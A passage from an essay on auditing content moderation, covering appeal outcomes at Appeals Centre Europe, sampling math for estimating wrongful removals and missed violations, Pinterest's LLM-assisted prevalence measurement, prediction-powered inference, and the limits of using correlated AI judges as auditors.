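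Surprisingly, then, about 2,160 of the 2,907 cases Appeals Centre Europe examined, or 74%, concerned posts that a platform had left up. Organisations that search for such posts brought many of these cases. Three of them, digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium, brought nearly half, more than 1,000. Another, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts during or after a single Champions League football match.

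These organisations find real problems. The centre sided with digiQ in 84% of the cases it examined, most of which concerned Slovak hate speech against groups such as Roma people, migrants and Muslims. The centre says automated filters had missed these posts or the platforms had never assessed them, which fits the concern that moderation is weaker in smaller languages. But the 84% figure isn't a miss rate, because digiQ chose which posts to submit. A country without a similar organisation would also hardly appear in the data, even if its moderation were worse.

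Where complaints come from seems to reflect this. Belgium and Slovakia, where two of the three organisations are based, are among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. Users also have to fill in the centre's form in one of seven languages, and Slovak isn't one of them. There were nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but over that year the centre began to accept cases about Instagram and suspended accounts, so the increase doesn't show that moderation got worse.

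### Whether anyone really looks again

Critics of automated moderation argue that human review of appeals can be a formality. Meta has promised that people will make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but taz's *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen*, published in October 2026, reports that Meta says it reviews appeals automatically. Both statements could be true if a person merely approves a model's recommendation. The German experiment with illegal posts showed that a single wrong suggestion from an AI can mislead many people.

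taz also describes two German content creators, one with about 390,000 followers and the other with more than 820,000, whose Instagram accounts Meta disabled. Meta told both that it would not restore the accounts, then restored them after appeals and public pressure. If the bans were mistakes, Meta's first answer to the appeals failed to catch them. A user with 200 followers would have had a harder time getting a second answer.

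The Oversight Board's summary decisions are further evidence of this. The Board issues one when Meta reverses its decision on a post after the Board has selected the case. Users must exhaust Meta's own appeals before going to the Board, so Meta had already had a chance to correct these decisions. In one recent example, Meta had removed posts by five users who used slurs about themselves or in a positive way. Meta apparently reversed its decisions just by looking more closely, which suggests that its earlier reviews were not very careful.

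Platforms reversed about 30% of contested decisions after internal appeals, so the appeals change outcomes on at least some platforms. The figure doesn't show whether people or software made the reversals.

Outside bodies provide better evidence that a second look changes decisions. Stieffatre reports that in the first half of 2025 these bodies examined more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned 52% of the platforms' decisions. A reversal doesn't always mean the platform made a mistake, since careful reviewers often disagree about borderline posts. Platforms have also rejected some of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions outright.

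The centre's independence is another possible concern, because it started with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board. But Instagram has the highest reversal rate for posts left up, which would be odd if the grant had made the centre lenient towards Meta. The centre may also have an incentive to favour users, because platforms usually pay for these proceedings and a dispute body needs users to keep bringing cases. It isn't possible to tell from the published numbers whether this incentive affects its judgment.

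The larger weakness is that platforms so far appear to carry out few of the rulings. The centre sent them more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' disputes and knows of only a handful that they carried out. After the Champions League match, it overturned Meta's decision in all 20 cases it had examined, many of them about comments comparing Black players to monkeys. Several of the posts were still on Instagram when the centre published its report. The centre made its 7,378 default rulings without examining the content. Most of them concern suspended accounts, and it lacks consistent data on whether platforms restored those accounts.

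A platform could test its appeals process by mixing in posts that an expert panel has already judged to be wrongly removed. If reviewers restored 90% of those posts without seeing the model's recommendation but only 50% when they saw it, the human check would be failing, and the number of appeals would not reveal it. The test posts would have to look like ordinary appeals, or reviewers would take more care with them than usual.

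## Auditing decisions that no one appeals

Users contest only a small, unrepresentative share of moderation decisions, so a platform must also check decisions that nobody complained about to learn its error rate. It can have people review a random sample of them. This takes little work and is accurate for wrongful removals. Violations that the system left up are much harder to measure, because almost everything left up is harmless.

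### How many removals people need to check

Suppose a platform draws n removals at random and people find that a share p of them were wrong. The 95% margin of error is

h = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), so n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h².

For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, n = 3.84 × 0.0196 / 0.000025, or about 3,012.

The formula leaves out the total number of removals, which matters only when the sample is a sizeable share of that total. Including it lowers the required sample from 3,012 to 3,003 for a platform that made a million removals, and makes no difference for one that made a billion. At two minutes per decision, reviewing 3,000 decisions takes 100 hours, or about two and a half weeks of one person's work. If the error rate is nearer 10%, as Meta's precision figures imply, the same sample has a margin of error of 1.1 percentage points.

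A larger sample doesn't correct for reviewers' mistakes. If reviewers wrongly object to 1% of the correct removals, a true error rate of 2% will look like 3%. The platform could have two more people judge the 90 or so removals that the first reviewer called wrong, along with a few hundred of the others. No reviewer should see the model's verdict, since people tend to defer to it.

### Three violations in 3,000 posts

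In the worked example at the start, a system left up 981,100 posts, of which 1,000 broke the rules. That is about 0.1%, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three violations. Finding three is consistent with anywhere from about 200 to 2,900 violations left up. Since the system correctly removed 9,000 posts, its miss rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 24%. Estimating the number of missed violations to within 10% would take about 272,000 human judgments, more than a quarter of all the posts.

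The platform can do better by sampling suspicious posts more heavily. Suppose a classifier marks 50,000 of the posts as suspicious, and these contain 950 of the 1,000 violations. People check 1,500 of the suspicious posts and 1,500 of the others.

| | Posts | Checked | Each checked post represents | Violations found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 50,000 | 1,500 | 33.3 | 28 | 933 |
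| Others | 931,100 | 1,500 | 620.7 | 0 | 0 |

Without the weights, 28 violations in 3,000 posts would give an estimated prevalence of 0.9%, which is nine times too high. With them, the estimate is 933 violations, and the margin for the suspicious group is about 340. The same number of human judgments now gives a much more useful estimate for that group.

The classifier's blind spots are still a problem. The audit found no violations in 1,500 of the 931,100 posts that nothing flagged as suspicious, which shows only that the violation rate among them is probably below 0.2%, or about 1,860 posts (a rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 / n, where n is the number of posts checked). Most of the missed violations could therefore be among these unflagged posts. To lower the limit to 200 posts, people would have to check about 14,000 of them.

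The gain also depends on the classifier. Among the tweets Tonneau and colleagues studied, the highest-scoring 3.2% contained only half of the hateful ones. With a classifier like that, even the best division of 3,000 checks would narrow the margin of error by less than a fifth.

### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest avoids the shortage of human judgments by having a language model label most of the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which the company has run daily for over a year. Like Meta, Pinterest measures the percentage of views that went to violating posts.

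Each day the system draws posts with a probability proportional to

views × (risk score + a small constant).

The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety classifiers, and posts without a score get a typical one. The constant gives even the least suspicious posts a chance of selection. A language model then reads the policy and labels each selected post. Pinterest uses these labels only for measurement, not to remove posts.

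To undo the oversampling, the system divides each post's views by its chance of being drawn. The views cancel out, which leaves a simple formula:

prevalence = Σ (violation / score) / Σ (1 / score)

Here "violation" is 1 if a post breaks the rules and 0 if it doesn't, and "score" includes the constant. Suppose the sample has 100 posts with a score of 0.5, of which 20 break the rules, and 900 posts with a score of 0.01, of which one does. The estimate is (20 / 0.5 + 1 / 0.01) / (100 / 0.5 + 900 / 0.01) = 140 / 90,200, or 0.16%. The one violation among the low-scoring posts contributes 100 of the 140. Without it, the estimate would be 0.04%. Pinterest's system identifies days when a few such posts dominate the result, and experts look at them.

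| Policy area | Posts labelled per day | Violations in the sample, compared with sampling by views alone | Smallest weekly change it can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0 times as many | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 11.4 times as many | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 10.8 times as many | 5.0% |

The changes in the last column are relative, so in area A a rise from 0.100% to 0.106% of views would probably be noticed. Dobi and colleagues treat such figures as a best case because they are calculated as if errors on different days were unrelated.

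Too much oversampling can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, sampling by risk score narrowed the margin of error by 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the margin 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the estimate. Making the risk scores much less accurate widened the margin by 63%, but the estimate stayed correct on average. A platform can therefore use a mediocre classifier to choose the sample without biasing the result.

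A mediocre labeller does bias it. If the language model catches a share r of violations and wrongly flags a share f of harmless posts, then

measured prevalence = r × true prevalence + f × (1 − true prevalence).

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, the detection rate (r) is 90% and the false-alarm rate (f) is 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost double the true figure. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms. It can also estimate the true prevalence using the Rogan–Gladen correction, but it normally reports the uncorrected figure internally and applies the correction when f exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

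Measuring the false-alarm rate f that precisely takes a lot of human work. By the 3 / n rule, people would have to check 30,000 randomly chosen harmless posts and find no false alarms to show that f is below 0.01%. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, but the paper doesn't say how many posts that is. The prevalence and error rates are confidential, so outsiders can check the method but not the results.

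### Correcting the model with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine many model labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the model's average over a large sample and add the average difference between human and model labels in a small one:

estimate = (model's average over N items) + (average of human − model over n items).

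The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the model's labels / N). Both samples must be random draws from the same set of decisions. The model can be biased, because the differences are used to measure the bias and remove it.

Suppose a model re-judges 100,000 removals and calls 6.4% of them wrong. People re-judge another 1,000, which the model also labels:

| | Model: wrong | Model: right |
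|---|---|---|
| People: wrong | 45 | 35 |
| People: right | 15 | 905 |

Of the 1,000 removals that people labeled, they called 80 wrong and the model called 60 wrong, an average difference of 2 percentage points. Correcting the model's estimate for this difference puts the share of wrong removals at 8.4%, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The human labels alone would have given 8.0%, with a margin of 1.7 points. Adding the model's labels improves precision about as much as adding 470 more human labels.

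*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) reports that an AI judge was off by about 13 points on R-Judge, a safety dataset. Prediction-powered methods corrected the error and gave 90% intervals that were 16% to 20% narrower than those from human labels alone, a modest but typical gain. The judge's uncorrected labels gave the narrowest interval, but it missed the true value.

The basic method can also do worse than ignoring the model. When N is very large and bias is small, it helps only if people and the model disagree on a smaller share of items than p(1 − p), where p is the rate being estimated. In the example, that limit is about 7%, and they disagreed on 5%. But for a violation with 0.1% prevalence, the limit is 0.1%. The labeller described above, with its 0.1% false-alarm rate, would disagree with people on 0.11% of posts, so it would not improve an estimate from a plain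 random sample.

A tuned version avoids this by multiplying the model's contribution by a number λ:

estimate = (human average) + λ × (model's average over N − model's average over n).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the model, and setting λ = 1 gives the basic method. The best value here is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 8.3% and a margin of 1.3 points. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, no method can be more precise than the tuned version in large samples without further assumptions. They also prove that even the basic version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

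How a platform divides its human checks can matter more than the formula it uses to estimate accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) used 200 human labels to estimate GPT-5.5's accuracy on exam questions, after sorting the answers by the model's confidence. Checking the same number of answers at each confidence level produced a typical error of 4.56 points. Checking in proportion to the number of answers at each level reduced the error to 2.46 points, slightly better than the 2.8 expected from a plain random sample. GPT-5.5 was wrong on about a fifth of the questions, so its mistakes were easy to find. When violations are rare, a proportional sample would find almost none.

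### A second model as the auditor

It would be cheaper still to let another model do all the checking. Kath and colleagues describe models being used to test moderation systems and search past decisions for bias. Whether that can measure missed violations depends on how often the two models miss the same ones. If each misses a share m and their errors have a correlation ρ, then

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m(1 − m).

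For two models that each miss 10%:

| Correlation | Missed by both | First model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |

Suppose there are 10,000 violations and the first model misses 1,000. The auditor catches 90% of violations in general, but if its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, it finds only 450 of the 1,000. If the platform knows the 90% rate and assumes the errors are independent, it will estimate that the first model missed 500 violations, half the real number.

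In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlap and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²). If they do so on 91%, which is halfway from 82% to 100%, their overlap is 0.5. The full measure also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

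Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a study of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were more correlated between models from the same company, but they were also highly correlated between accurate models from different companies. When a model graded a less accurate one, it overestimated that model's accuracy because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. An auditing model that shares a moderation system's mistakes would likewise overestimate the system's accuracy.

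The newest figures are higher than the 0.5 in the example. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on a general test and 0.60 on a safety test. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

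At a correlation of 0.56, three judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent ones. Ten judgments from small open models, with a correlation of 0.21, provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judgments.

Some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong, and each model independently made real mistakes on another 4%, the models would appear to be about 92% accurate with a correlation of 0.46. That is close to the result on the general test. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors barely changed the correlation among the small models, but those models make so many mistakes that a few bad labels would hardly matter. I think their figure for the leading models probably overstates how much those models' real mistakes overlap. An audit that treats human judgment as the standard still has the same practical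 problem, though, because a second model can't reveal cases where both models disagree with people.

A second AI judge can also repeat the first one's most confident mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, the model that returns a choice and a probability, with three language models on tasks such as grading essays and chatbot replies. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Sending Jev's uncertain cases to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

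Adding more models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority didn't always choose the correct answer.

A weaker but different model may be a more useful auditor. In Hossain and colleagues' general test, the errors of leading models and small open models correlated at only 0.07. Small models make many more mistakes, so a platform shouldn't let them overrule a leading model, but it could use disagreements between the two to choose posts for people to check.

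But low agreement alone doesn't show that a model is a good auditor. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) found that Llama Guard's chance-corrected agreement with two other safety models was 0.34 and 0.30, about half the agreement between those two. Llama Guard follows a different list of harms, with more weight on privacy and intellectual property, so many of its disagreements may come from different rules and be little help in identifying which model made a mistake.

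The best use of a second model is probably to find suspicious posts for the audit sample. People would check many of the posts on which the models disagree and a smaller random sample of those on which they agree, weighted as before. The random sample is essential because every violation that both models missed is among the posts on which they agree.

### Detecting a change after an update

Detecting a change in an error rate takes more human judgments than measuring the rate once. A platform would need about 3,800 judgments before the update and another 3,800 after it to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate on removals rose from 2% to 3%.

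A platform that is updating its moderation system can save most of the auditing work by running the old and new versions on the same posts before switching. Suppose they give different verdicts on 1,000 of 50,000 random posts, or 2%. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the 1,000 disagreements can affect the difference between their error rates. People judge 400 of these without knowing which version gave which verdict, and side with the new version 220 times and the old one 180 times. The new version's error rate is then lower by 2% × (220 − 180) / 400 = 0.2 points, with a margin of about 0.2 points. Auditing a separate sample of 3,000 posts for each version would give a margin of about 0.7 points. The comparison doesn't detect mistakes that both versions make, so the platform still needs a random audit of the new system.

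When a platform changes its moderation model, it needs new human labels to correct the model that audits it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied what happens when researchers measure a judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. On biology questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, could barely separate right from wrong answers by Gemma 3, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers. Reusing error rates here made the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. A platform that keeps its old correction after changing its moderation model risks making the same mistake about which model is better.

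A change in the model used to measure violations can be mistaken for a change in what people post. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, tested several models on posts that experts had labelled for adult content. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's false-alarm rate was 47.7 points higher than a single human reviewer's. With a prompt designed to avoid false alarms, GPT-5's rate was 0.5 points lower than the reviewer's, but the share of violations it caught was also 10.3 points lower. Many of these posts were borderline, so the differences would be much smaller on ordinary posts, but switching between these two setups could still make measured prevalence jump.

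Pinterest uses this expert set for two checks. It regularly reruns the same model and prompt on the same old posts, and any change in the results points to a technical fault. It also tests the model on newly added posts, where worse results suggest that users are posting things the model doesn't handle well. When the policy changes, experts relabel the old posts under the new rules before anyone judges the models, which shows how many correct answers have changed.

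A platform that tests for a change every day at the usual 5% level should expect about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changes. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them. They are wider than ordinary intervals, but an auditor can stop as soon as the answer is clear. Pinterest instead compares weekly averages. After an alert, it relabels the same posts and has experts check the ones that most affect the estimate, because labelling errors tend to raise the measured prevalence of rare violations.

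### Keeping people who can judge

A platform that cuts most of its reviewers can still afford auditors. The amount of work depends mainly on how many separate error rates the platform wants to measure. Estimating one for each of the EU's 24 official languages, from 3,000 removals per language, takes 72,000 judgments. At two minutes each, that is 2,400 hours, or somewhat more than one full-time job for a year. Having three people judge every case would triple the hours. The cost is small for a large platform, but finding people who know each language and the policy is harder.

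It is worth paying for several judgments per case. In Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three ordinary reviewers caught 4.0 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer did, and its false-alarm rate was 2.8 points lower. Even so, the company relies on a smaller group of specialists for its expert set. To use their time well, it trains a small model to recognise posts like those already in the set and sends the specialists posts that look different.

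A test set that deliberately over-represents rare and difficult posts can't replace the random sample, because a model's accuracy on it doesn't show how accurate moderation is across the platform. The set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Once engineers have rewritten a prompt many times to do better on the same posts, a good score may only show that the prompt suits those posts. The platform should keep some labelled posts away from the engineers and replace them regularly.

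As reviewers leave, a platform may turn to labels that a model wrote and a person approved, but an audit based on those labels would miss some of the model's mistakes.

### Who draws the sample

Pinterest and Meta both measure their own performance. The people who run a moderation system benefit from a low error rate, and small choices, such as leaving out a difficult language or counting borderline removals as correct, can lower the reported rate. At a minimum, a separate team should draw the sample of decisions to audit, and the people who run the model shouldn't know which decisions are in it.

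On an open network, outsiders can audit some moderation decisions without permission. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, researchers labelled posts that Bluesky had moderated and judged 83.7% of them to be violations. On most platforms, outsiders can't see what was removed. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), which examines sampling under the Digital Services Act, points out that a sample of public posts contains only what is still online when researchers collect it. They can use the sample to look for missed violations, but not for wrongful removals.

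The Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the auditors can ask for internal data. If the platform chooses the sample, the auditor has to trust that choice. It would be safer for the platform to store every decision with the post as it looked at the time, and to give the auditor a hash of the complete list before the auditor picks the random numbers that select the sample. If the platform later altered the list, the hash would no longer match. The platform could still omit decisions before making the list, so the auditor should compare the number of removals on it with the number of notices sent to users.

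The auditor also needs posts that the platform left up, including those in closed groups. Closed-group posts are private, so the auditor would probably have to check them on the platform's own computers, with names hidden where possible.

The regulator should see the error rates for each policy and language, with margins of error and the number of decisions checked. The public could see nearly all of this, although spammers might use very detailed figures to find the rules the platform enforces poorly. The platform should restore any posts the audit finds were wrongly removed. This would barely change the overall error rate, since the sample contains only a few dozen of what may be millions of mistakes. But if many of the mistakes in the sample involve the same rule, the platform can search its other removals under that rule and correct any mistakes it finds.
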